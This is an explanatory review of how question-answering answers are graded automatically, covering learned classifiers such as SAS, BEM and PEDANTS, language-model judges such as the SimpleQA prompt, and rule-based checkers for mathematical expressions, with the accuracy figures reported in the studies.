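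| More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | right |
| Shared words don't make answers equivalent | Which group has a higher likelihood of brain damage? | group A | group B | wrong |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate statements fail | Which city is France's capital? | The capital of France is Paris | Paris is the largest city in France | wrong |
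| Correct answers missing from the list count | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | right |

These rules are more specific than the asymmetric definition, and they make the role of the question clearer. If the question is when Joe Biden became president and the reference is "Jan 20, 2021", the answer "2021" fails because dates must be exact. "1945" passes against "Sep 2, 1945" when the question asks what year the Second World War ended. By the same reasoning, "the 16th century" would fail against "1524" unless the question asked only for a rough date.

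The last rule goes beyond equivalence. A grader can't infer from "2015, 2017" that the Warriors won again in 2022, so applying the rule takes knowledge of basketball. The rule also gives sensible results when the answer to a question has changed since the reference was written.

People can still disagree about how to apply the rules. Li and colleagues reject "a rock" where the reference is "a boulder", because a rock can be any size. But they follow a *Jeopardy!* ruling that accepted "endoscope" for "laparoscope", although an endoscope can be any of several instruments. Annotators who applied the rules to 6,626 answers from several tests reached an α of 0.75, below the 0.84 for the SQuAD pairs.

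### Two earlier models: SAS and LERC

Semantic Answer Similarity, or SAS, is an early attempt to replace word overlap with a learned score. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) used RoBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Their model had already been trained to rate how similar two sentences are. It reads both answers together and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. It gives "tens of thousands" a score of 0.55 against the reference answer "40,000" for the number of plant species in the Amazon region.

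The researchers labelled 942 pairs of SQuAD answers as different, roughly similar or equivalent, and measured how well the scores correlated with the labels. On pairs with at least one word in common, the correlation was 0.75 for SAS and 0.60 for token F1, where 1 would be perfect. On pairs with no words in common, where F1 is always 0, the correlation for SAS was 0.56. On NQ-Open, SAS had much lower correlations for the same two groups, at 0.54 and 0.31. The NQ-Open labels came from EfficientQA and recorded whether an answer was correct, which can't always be determined from similarity alone.

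SAS doesn't take the question as input, so it can't use it to determine that "secondary school" is enough when the question is which teachers are retiring. It is also unreliable with numbers and names. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report a score of 0.09 for "11" followed by "eleven", and 0.89 for the opposite order. Bulian and colleagues' definition is deliberately asymmetric, but it would not justify this gap, since neither answer contains more information than the other.

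Names were the largest source of errors on NQ-Open, so Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus collected about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures, including some pairs that referred to the same person, and trained a related model on them. On NQ-Open pairs without a shared word, the model's rank correlation with the human labels rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

LERC scores a candidate answer using the question and passage as well as the reference answer. To build it, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *MOCHA*, collected human scores from 1 to 5 for 40,000 candidate answers from six reading-comprehension tests. They first trained BERT, a small language model from Google, on multiple-choice tests to decide which of two answers was correct, or whether both were. They then trained it to predict the human scores.

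In each test, Chen and colleagues used a collection that they had left out of LERC's training on human scores. LERC's average correlation with the human scores was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a BERT model trained on general sentence similarity and 0.62 for METEOR, an older measure of word overlap that recognises synonyms. LERC's advantage came from the four tests with freely worded answers. On the other two, whose answers are mostly short extracts from the passage, the BERT model did as well or slightly better.

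They also wrote 200 pairs of candidates in which a small change makes one answer worse than the other. For a passage in which Taylor gives Kendall a raise, "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is a good description of Taylor and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is a bad one, though both use the same words. LERC scored the better candidate higher in 80% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

### BEM

BEM, short for "BERT matching", starts from the same small, 110-million-parameter BERT model as LERC. Bulian and colleagues trained it on their 9,090 labelled pairs in a single pass, which took less than five minutes on Google's specialised hardware. It reads the candidate, the reference and the question, in that order, and estimates the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the reference. A cut-off of 0.56 worked best on the training data, but using it instead of the natural 0.5 makes almost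 no difference.

The researchers compared three kinds of input on XLNet's answers. Given only the two answers, the classifier agreed with 89.3% of the ratings. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. They estimate that only 2% to 3% of pairs require reading the passage closely, so the classifier had few examples to learn from and a lot of irrelevant text to process. The final version leaves the passage out.

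| Grader | Agreement with ratings on the SQuAD test pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact match, which rejects them all | 54.7% |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 76.0% |
| LERC, best cut-off | 80.7% |
| Token F1, best cut-off | 82.9% |
| BEM, best cut-off | 89.8% |

Much of BEM's apparent lead over token F1 disappears when F1 uses a suitable cut-off, only about 0.2 for these pairs. BEM still makes about 40% fewer errors than F1 with that cut-off. It also comes close to the limit set by human agreement, which was 92% between two raters, measured mostly on XLNet's answers. A symmetrised version of BEM scored only 84.6%, so the model seems to have learned that the two answers play different roles.

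The comparison with LERC gives BEM an advantage, because BEM was both trained and tested on answer pairs from SQuAD. LERC was trained on other datasets, with scores on a five-point scale rather than yes/no labels. The comparison did not include SAS.

BEM's estimates of whole systems' accuracy were also closer to the human figure. Human raters' judgments gave BiDAF an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 71.6% from exact match, 80.8% from token F1 and 84.6% from BEM, which was slightly too high. BEM also depends less on having many reference answers. With one reference per question instead of about three, F1 scores fell by around 7.5 points and BEM scores by around 4.

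### PEDANTS

Li and colleagues wanted a grader that would need little more computation than string matching. Their grader, PEDANTS, uses logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its forerunner, described in *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), takes as input the words of the question and both answers, weighted so that rare words count for more, and the candidate's token F1, precision and recall.

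PEDANTS adds two predictions to these features. One small classifier predicts the type of question (who, why, how, what, when, where or which) and another predicts which of the seven rules applies. A final classifier uses the features and both predictions to decide whether the answer is right.

The extra features matter because pairs with the same word overlap can require opposite verdicts. "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021". The first pair answers a "who" question, and the rule about aliases makes the two names equivalent. The second answers a "when" question, where the rule about exact dates means "2021" is not equivalent to the full date.

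The researchers trained PEDANTS on the 9,090 SQuAD pairs, 1,688 answers they labelled themselves and 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the rules. GPT-4 was a poor judge of numbers and often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. The researchers checked 300 of its examples, mainly of this kind, changed 180 verdicts and removed 65 examples. They checked few of the others by hand, so PEDANTS may reproduce some of GPT-4's mistakes.

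The classifier takes up 5 MB and grades 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. A BEM-style RoBERTa classifier takes up 499 MB and needs five minutes on a graphics card. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120.

Li and colleagues compared these graders with human verdicts on eight tests. For the first six tests in the table, each figure is an average across answers from three language models.

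| Test | Exact match | Token F1 | RoBERTa classifier | PEDANTS | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 83.1% | 70.6% | 86.6% | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 73.5% | 83.0% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| NarrativeQA | 62.9% | 59.2% | 90.4% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| CoQA | 77.8% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 78.0% | 90.9% |
| BioMRC | 42.5% | 36.1% | 86.9% | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| MS MARCO | 42.5% | 33.7% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 88.5% |
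| MOCHA | 65.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| *Jeopardy!* | 50.0% | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The exact-match column must come from a more lenient rule than the usual one. Identical texts always have an F1 of 1, so token F1 would accept every answer that the usual rule accepts. On MS MARCO, however, the exact-match rule accepted about 30% of two models' answers, while token F1 accepted 16%.

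PEDANTS does best on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, where answers are short and factual, and it beats the much larger RoBERTa classifier on both. It is no better than token F1 on CoQA, a test of conversations about a passage, and clearly worse on MOCHA. Its vocabulary is limited to the words in its training data, so it can't recognise that "cold" and "chilly" mean the same, and it may fail even on "apple" and "apples".

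PEDANTS ranked models more accurately than its judgements of individual answers would suggest. On NarrativeQA, it put the three models in the same order as human judges did, while exact match reversed that order.

### Answers unlike those in SQuAD

BEM doesn't read a passage, so it can also grade answers to questions that come without one. Bulian and colleagues tested it on 300 answers to NQ-Open questions, all of which exact match had rejected. They agreed with BEM on 87% of the answers, slightly less than on SQuAD. But the system that produced these answers copied them from Wikipedia, so they looked much like SQuAD answers. In the 2023 study, by contrast, BEM accepted many long answers from a language model that contained invented details.

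BEM did far worse on ROPES, a reading test about cause and effect. Li and colleagues had a language model answer 1,688 ROPES questions and graded the answers by hand. BEM's grades differed from theirs on 702 answers, or 42%. Token F1's differed on 51 with a cut-off of 0.5 and on 303 with a cut-off of 0.3. BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A".

The team that did the labelling also built the rival classifier, but those verdicts are obviously wrong even without a rubric. The team points out that such words lie close together in the model's internal representation of meaning. The training data probably made this worse. About 70% of BEM's training pairs are equivalent, and many differ only in how much of a phrase they include, so training did little to teach it that two similar words can be opposite answers.

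It is harder to judge from the published figures how well classifiers grade long answers, because most of the answers in these tests were right. On MS MARCO, a test of real search queries with answers in sentences, human annotators accepted 85% to 89% of the three models' answers. A grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with them 87.6% of the time on average, more often than either the RoBERTa classifier or PEDANTS did.

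Li and colleagues also report how many of each model's answers PEDANTS accepted, and its error rates can be calculated from those figures. On MS MARCO, it rejected 15% to 16% of the right answers and accepted 38% to 46% of the wrong ones. It recognises far more right answers than exact match does, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a particular answer is wrong.

The *Jeopardy!* test is harder still. It consists of 504 contestants' responses on which the show reversed its initial ruling. Half of the responses are right and half are wrong. Exact match scores 50% by rejecting all of them, and no other grader in the table does better. One question asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written an encyclopaedia entry about. The reference was "Moscow", but the judges eventually accepted "Saint Petersburg" because Russia changed its capital during his lifetime. A classifier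 trained to recognise equivalence has no way to reach that verdict, because the two names are not equivalent.

### Use of the classifiers

Until at least 2024, researchers who trained question-answering models rarely evaluated them with a trained classifier. Li and colleagues examined fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024, of which twelve used exact match or token F1 and one used GPT-4. In mathematics, researchers have since fine-tuned larger language models as verifiers.

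The RoBERTa model behind SAS was still in use in 2026. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) includes it among several models for estimating how similar questionnaire items are. That work doesn't involve grading answers, so it isn't evidence that anyone still grades with SAS.

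## How reliably do language models judge factual answers against a reference?

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. Unlike BEM or PEDANTS, it needs no training on labelled answer pairs. When answers are short and each question has one clear answer, good judges give the same verdict as a person more than 90% of the time. They are less reliable on long or vague answers. Some also reject answers that match the reference, because the reference contradicts what the model learned in training.

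### What the judge receives

A judge usually receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and instructions. Because it has the reference, it doesn't need to know the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) calls this arrangement answer matching, and reports that judges without a reference agreed poorly with human graders. The judge uses the question to decide how much of the reference a candidate must contain, and the instructions to settle cases on which sensible people would disagree.

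SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, made grading easier by restricting the questions. For example, a question writer couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the SimpleQA grading prompt as the de facto standard for grading factual answers.

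The prompt contains rules and worked examples, and the judge replies with one of three letters, each standing for a verdict. Wei and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, where the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst".

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
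| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The response lacks part of the reference but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third verdict separates models that guess from models that admit they don't know, and it affects the test's main score. If *c* answers are correct, *i* are incorrect and *n* are not attempted, the F-score is

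2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

This F-score differs from token F1. An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted question, so a judge that confuses the two changes the F-score even if it recognises every correct answer. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Their F-scores were only 3.4 points apart, at 38.4 and 35.0, because Claude did not attempt 35% of the questions.

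Under several rules, what a candidate may leave out depends on the question. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California" when the question asks for a city, and "Michelle" is enough when it asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife. If the reference is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding" and the question asks only which episode, either the number or the title will do. The judge should also accept misspelt names if it is clear who is meant.

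Hedging is acceptable if the response contains the full reference answer and nothing incorrect. For a question about the names of Obama's children, a response that gives Malia and Sasha as the names most people would say, but expresses uncertainty, counts as correct. A response that offers all three pairs of Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, and Joey and Malia as possible answers is incorrect.

The prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", then "124k" and "115k" pass and "113k" fails, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. A later example in the prompt contradicts this rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m.

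Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the judge on two, though they didn't formally study its accuracy. They learned more about false rejections when they checked the questions themselves. After two people had agreed on each reference answer, a third answered 1,000 of the questions. The judge rejected 56 of these answers, but the researchers found that 15 of the 56 were right. So 27% of the rejections were mistaken, but if the 944 answers it accepted were all right, the judge rejected only about 1.6% of the right answers.

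### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, corrected some of the references and revised the grading prompt. To find the prompt's weak points, they had the judge grade each response ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. These responses often added information, gave an approximate number, claimed that the answer didn't exist, or hedged.

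The new references for numerical questions include an acceptable range. Counts up to about 50 must be exact. The margin is about 1% for larger numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The grader rejected 8,333 with the old prompt but accepts it with the new one because it lies between 8,199 and 8,365.

A stated range leaves the judge less to decide, but it can also make the grading lenient. Another question asks for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and an answer that is off by 100,000 would now pass, though it would fail under the quiz rules that Li and colleagues adopted. Adding the ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

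A response that lists several guesses must now commit to one, which the judge grades. If it doesn't, the verdict is "not attempted", whereas under the old prompt it was "incorrect". The response about Malia, Sasha, Jackie and Joey therefore adds half as much to the F-score's denominator as before.

The revised prompt also limits the judge to the part of the response that answers the question. Additional statements don't matter unless they contradict the reference. This makes sense for measuring whether a model knows a particular fact, but a response that gives the right name and then invents a biography can pass.

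### Early comparisons with human labels

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built EVOUNA, a collection of graded answers for testing automatic graders. They put questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA to five systems and graded the answers by hand. After removing unsuitable questions, they had 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA.

They compared their grades with those from word matching and from GPT-3.5 acting as a judge. For FiD, a system that searches Wikipedia and gives short answers, word matching meant checking whether the answer matched a reference exactly. For the four chat-style systems, it meant checking whether a reference appeared anywhere in the response. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

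| System | Accuracy, human grading | Accuracy, word matching | Word matching's agreement with humans | GPT-3.5 judge's agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 82.3% | 69.5% |

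The rankings by word matching and by human judgment differ in the order of only one pair, although Wang and colleagues say they diverge significantly. FiD ranks above ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 by word matching and below it by human judgment. On TriviaQA the two rankings are identical.

The judge did well on FiD's short answers and badly on the long ones from Bing Chat, a chatbot that searches the web. A grader that accepted every Bing Chat answer would have agreed with the humans 79.9% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the judge did. A second human agreed with the first on at least 95.5% of each system's answers, so the answers weren't especially hard for people to grade.

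The researchers gave the judge only one sentence of instructions, asking whether the answer was correct according to the question and the references. Bing Chat tended to end its replies by asking whether the user wanted to know more. The researchers deleted these questions because they worried that the judge would answer them instead of grading.

### Why high agreement can hide a wrong score

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose an easy setting so that they could attribute any errors to the judges. They took 400 TriviaQA questions, collected answers from nine language models, and compared eleven judges and two forms of string matching with human labels. On a sample of 1,200 answers, individual human annotators agreed with the majority verdict of three 98.5% of the time.

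Most of the judges also had high percentage agreement with the human labels. But, as on MS MARCO, this measure overstates how good a judge is when most answers are right. A judge that accepted everything would agree with people on 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

Thakur and colleagues therefore recommend Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

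π = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

*p*ₑ is the square of the two graders' average acceptance rate plus the square of their average rejection rate. For the judge that accepts everything, the average acceptance rate is (100% + 91.5%)/2, or 95.75%, so *p*ₑ is 0.9575² + 0.0425², or about 0.919. The judge's π is −0.04, no better than chance.

Percentage agreement also doesn't show whether a judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in the accuracy it reports. Thakur and colleagues publish scores for each model, which show how far off real judges are.

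| Grader | Scott's π with human labels | Average accuracy it reports for the nine models | Largest gap from human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | | 69.8% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% | 4.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% | 18.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0% | 26.3 points |
| Reference appears in the response | 0.64 | 55.0% | 21.5 points |

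Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but overstated the accuracy of the models it graded by 13 points on average. Even the two large Llama judges were off by more than 7 points on a chat version of Llama 2, although the paper reports a gap of up to 5 points for the best judges.

A judge can get models' accuracy wrong and still rank them well. String matching understated the accuracy of all nine models by 10 to 22 points, but because it was consistently strict, its ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. The correlation for Mistral 7B's ranking was 0.98. A researcher who only wants to know which of two very different models is better may not need an expensive judge.

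The judges' mistakes were mostly accepting wrong answers. Thakur and colleagues describe each judge by *P*_c, the probability that it gives the correct verdict without guessing, and *P*₊, the probability that it says "correct" when it guesses. The probability of accepting a wrong answer is then (1 − *P*_c)*P*₊, and that of rejecting a right one is (1 − *P*_c)(1 − *P*₊). For GPT-4 Turbo, with estimates of 0.87 and 0.69, these are about 9% and 4%. For Llama 2 70B, with estimates of 0.66 and 0.99, they are 34% and less than 1%.

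Some judges also failed on answers that should have been easy to grade. The researchers submitted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to every question, and Llama 2 70B accepted many of them. The researchers suggest that when an answer is unrelated to the question, a judge may mistakenly grade one of the references instead. Many judges also rejected some answers copied word for word from the references.

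### More recent comparisons

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) tested judges on four reading-comprehension collections whose questions often require arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. They sampled 50 questions from each collection and used answers from eight language models. One annotator labelled each question's answers. They dropped 39 of the 200 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 1,288 answers. The judges saw the passage as well as the question, reference and candidate answer, and the prompt included six graded examples.

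The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels. The correlation was 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for exact match. For one of the eight models, exact match accepted no answers in the labelled sample. It often rejected answers such as "93.5%" because the reference was "93.5".

Judges that all outperform exact match can still give different accuracy scores for the same model. Ho and colleagues also graded the models' answers to about 1,000 questions from each collection, using a judge only when exact match had rejected an answer. The table shows results for four of the models on Quoref, a collection that tests whether a reader can work out whom or what a passage refers to.

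| Answering model | Exact match | Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | Judge: Mistral 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 33.7% | 61.1% | 76.0% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 70.7% | 83.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The choice of judge changes the measured accuracy of Mistral 7B by 23 points, but changes Llama 3.1 70B's by only 4. It also changes the ranking. Mistral 7B comes last with two of the judges, but second when Llama 3.3 70B is the judge. Ho and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model. They found judges most useful for numbers and dates, and less reliable for answers such as occupations.

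Validations from 2026 found high agreement between judges and labels on short answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a paper on how well models' uncertainty can be measured, uses separate grading prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions. A human annotator labelled 50 responses from each model for each type of question, and agreed with the judge on 98.0% of responses to single-answer questions, 99.3% for questions with several answers and 100% for ambiguous questions. The 100% figure is weak evidence about judging answer equivalence, because under the prompt for ambiguous questions the judge mainly checks whether the response gives a definite answer. For AMA-Bench, another 2026 question set, the judge was right on 278 of 300 labelled answers (92.67%).

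A single percentage doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly right answers rejected or wrong answers accepted. A 2026 validation on legal questions gives the full confusion matrix, which separates the two. Human graders considered 72.0% of the answers right, and the judge rejected 15% of these (10.8% of all answers). Of the 28.0% that were wrong, the judge accepted about 3% (0.9% of all answers).

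This judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but most of its mistakes were rejecting correct answers, so its grades would give an accuracy of 62.1% when the true figure was 72.0%. Most of the judges on TriviaQA were lenient instead. The legal answers are longer than a few words, which leaves more room for a judge to find fault, so the result may not carry over to names and dates.

### Long answers and vague answers

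Long answers can cause errors in both directions. In the 2023 study of NQ-Open, judges accepted some answers that contained invented details, and GPT-4 did so less often than InstructGPT. The judge in EVOUNA mostly rejected correct answers. It disagreed with the humans on 30.5% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, but only 20.1% of Bing Chat's answers were wrong, so the judge must have wrongly rejected at least 10.4% of all the answers. The F1 score published with these figures suggests it wrongly rejected many more. If that score measures performance on the correct answers, as the word-matching results imply, the judge rejected about 35% of the correct answers and accepted about 11% of the wrong ones.

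Whether an invented detail should count against an answer also depends on the grading instructions. Thakur and colleagues' annotators allowed extra information only if it wasn't incorrect. The revised SimpleQA prompt tells the judge to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference. A judge that follows this prompt perfectly would therefore accept some answers that the annotators would reject.

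Language model judges tend to accept vague answers that people reject. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 responses from a small Llama 2 model and checked which ones two of the best judges had caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the responses that named the wrong person or thing, but 33.9% of those that gave only part of the required information. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were 96.6% and 23.3%. In one example of a partial answer, the response listed the Tudor monarchs as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", while the reference had "Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I".

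A difference in instructions may explain part of this. Under the annotators' guidelines, an answer such as "December" was wrong if the reference was "December 20", but the short prompt printed in the paper has no such rule. The SimpleQA prompt, by contrast, allows some incomplete answers, such as "Michelle" for "Michelle Obama". Adding the guidelines to the prompt helped little. The best judges' overall agreement with people changed little across prompts of 45 to 301 tokens, and the longer prompts made several weaker judges worse.

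A judge can give partial credit instead of marking every answer right or wrong. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has the judge give 0 for no match with the reference, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact match. A second prompt presents the candidate and the reference in a different order, and the final score is the average of the two scores, divided by 4. An answer that gets a 2 and a 4 scores 0.75. Averaging reduces the effect of the order, but anyone who wants to report accuracy still has to decide how to count a score of 0.75.

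### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge has learned many facts from its training data, and some may contradict the reference. To test the effect of such conflicts, Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with false ones. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5.

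For each question, they wrote one candidate that matched the original reference and one that matched the false reference. Thirteen judges then used the SimpleQA prompt to grade both candidates against both references. A judge that follows the reference should accept whichever candidate matches it.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is "Shere Khan", and the random replacement is "Bing Russell". GPT-4o, asked to explain its reasoning first, correctly noted that the reference was wrong and that the answer was Shere Khan, and it rejected a candidate that named Bing Russell. A grader that is supposed to follow the reference should have accepted that candidate.

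The table shows how often some of the judges accepted each kind of answer on NQ-Open when the reference was false. In each cell, the first percentage is for random replacements and the second is for plausible mistakes.

| Judge | Accepts the false answer that matches the reference | Accepts the true answer that doesn't match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% / 71.2% | 8.3% / 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% / 80.7% | 8.2% / 6.1% |
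| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% / 98.4% | 25.9% / 12.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74.9% / 99.3% | 35.4% / 26.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 50.6% / 96.0% | 11.3% / 16.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2% / 99.3% | 16.4% / 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% / 99.6% | 7.4% / 3.0% |

The random replacements are a severe test, since real references are seldom as obviously wrong as "Bing Russell". When the references contained plausible mistakes, which are closer to the errors in real question sets, most of these judges accepted matching candidates at least 96% of the time, but GPT-4o still rejected 29% of them.

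Lee and colleagues found that judges overruled the reference most when the subject was well known. They also did so more when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The researchers also tested questions that a judge had itself answered differently from the original reference. The judge graded about as accurately with that reference as it did when its own answer replaced it. So a judge's ordinary mistakes may harm its grading less than the knowledge it is confident about.

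A judge that overrules a correct reference makes grading errors. This could happen when the reference is more recent than the judge's training data, for example after a new record or a change of office-holder, although the results suggest that judges defer to the reference more readily on such questions. If the reference is wrong, as with "K'iche" in NQ-Open, a judge that overrules it can grade correctly by rejecting the false answer and accepting the true one.

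When given plausible false references, GPT-4o rejected 29% of the false answers that matched the reference but accepted only 3% of the true answers that didn't. A model that answered correctly would therefore almost always be marked wrong. The share of false references also varies widely between tests. Ho and colleagues discarded nearly a fifth of their sampled questions because the references were false, while Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults of any kind.

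Telling the judge to use only the reference reduces but does not eliminate the accuracy lost when references are altered. With random replacements for the NQ-Open references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy was 37.3 points lower than with the originals. The instruction reduced this drop to 22.5 points. Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict increased the drop to 40.3 points, and on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2. When the NQ-Open replacements were plausible mistakes, asking for reasoning reduced the drop from 13.0 points to 8.1. Reasoning seems to help GPT-4o compare the answers when the reference is believable, but to give it more opportunity to depart from the reference when it isn't.

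### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Larger judges don't necessarily follow the reference more closely. With random replacements on NQ-Open, accuracy fell by 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion. Lee and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that using a larger model doesn't remove the weakness.

Their own results are more encouraging for models trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 7.2 points, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version of the same size. GPT-5 lost only 2.8, and no more than that on any of the four collections. Asking GPT-4o to "reason first" didn't have the same effect, so the training probably matters more than the wording of the prompt.

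Even with reasoning, not every model judged answers only against the reference. With random false references on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B had largely stopped rejecting answers that matched the reference, accepting 92.7% of them, but it still accepted 76% of the true answers that didn't match.

A judge that follows the reference closely also reproduces the reference's mistakes. When given a plausible but false reference, GPT-5 accepted the matching false answer 99.6% of the time and rejected the true one 97% of the time, as its instructions require. A stronger model can't settle how to grade vague answers either, because the same answer can be correct under one set of instructions and incorrect under another.

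Using a judge only where string matching fails can limit its errors. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (October 2026) checks answers to search questions by exact match first and sends only the misses to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The judge therefore can't reject an answer that is identical to a reference, as GPT-4 once did with "Jermaine Jackson". It can still reject the reference answer when it appears in a full sentence. If the reference is false, an answer that repeats it word for word passes without reaching the judge.

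## How does a program test whether two mathematical expressions are equal?

Suppose a problem's reference answer is √2/2 and a model answers 1/√2. These are equal because multiplying the top and bottom of 1/√2 by √2 gives √2/2. A rule-based checker can rewrite both texts in a standard notation and compare them, use algebra software to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result is zero, or compare their decimal values. The first method fails on this pair, but the other two succeed.

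### Rewriting the text

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tried to make exact match work for the 12,500 competition problems in MATH by writing every reference answer to the same rules. For example, probabilities are written as simplified fractions, and polynomials are written with the highest power first. To remove differences in notation, a script then deletes spaces, degree signs, dollar signs and units from both the reference and the candidate answer. It also standardizes shorthand, so that `\dfrac{\sqrt2}{2}` becomes `\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}`.

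The candidate `\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}` is already in the script's standard notation, so the script leaves it unchanged and rejects it because its text differs from the reference answer's. Even √2/2 fails if the model writes it with a slash, because the rule that turns a slash into `\frac` only works for whole numbers.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their rules cover nearly all the ways in which two answers can be equivalent in practice. Their examples are 0.5 and 1/2, and a polynomial with its factors in a different order. In widely copied versions of the script, however, one line replaces the text "0.5" with `\frac{1}{2}`, but no line converts 0.25 or reorders factors. The formatting rules also apply only to the people who wrote the reference answers, so a model that has never seen the rules can easily break them.

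*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematical language model Minerva, prints a longer script in full. The script deletes more than twenty words and units, including "dollars", "ways" and "childrentickets", the last of which was presumably added to fix a single problem. It also keeps only the text after the last equals sign. This turns "x = 5" into "5", as intended, but it also turns both x² + y² = 1 and x + y = 1 into "1", so the script would accept the equation of a line when the correct answer is the equation of a circle.

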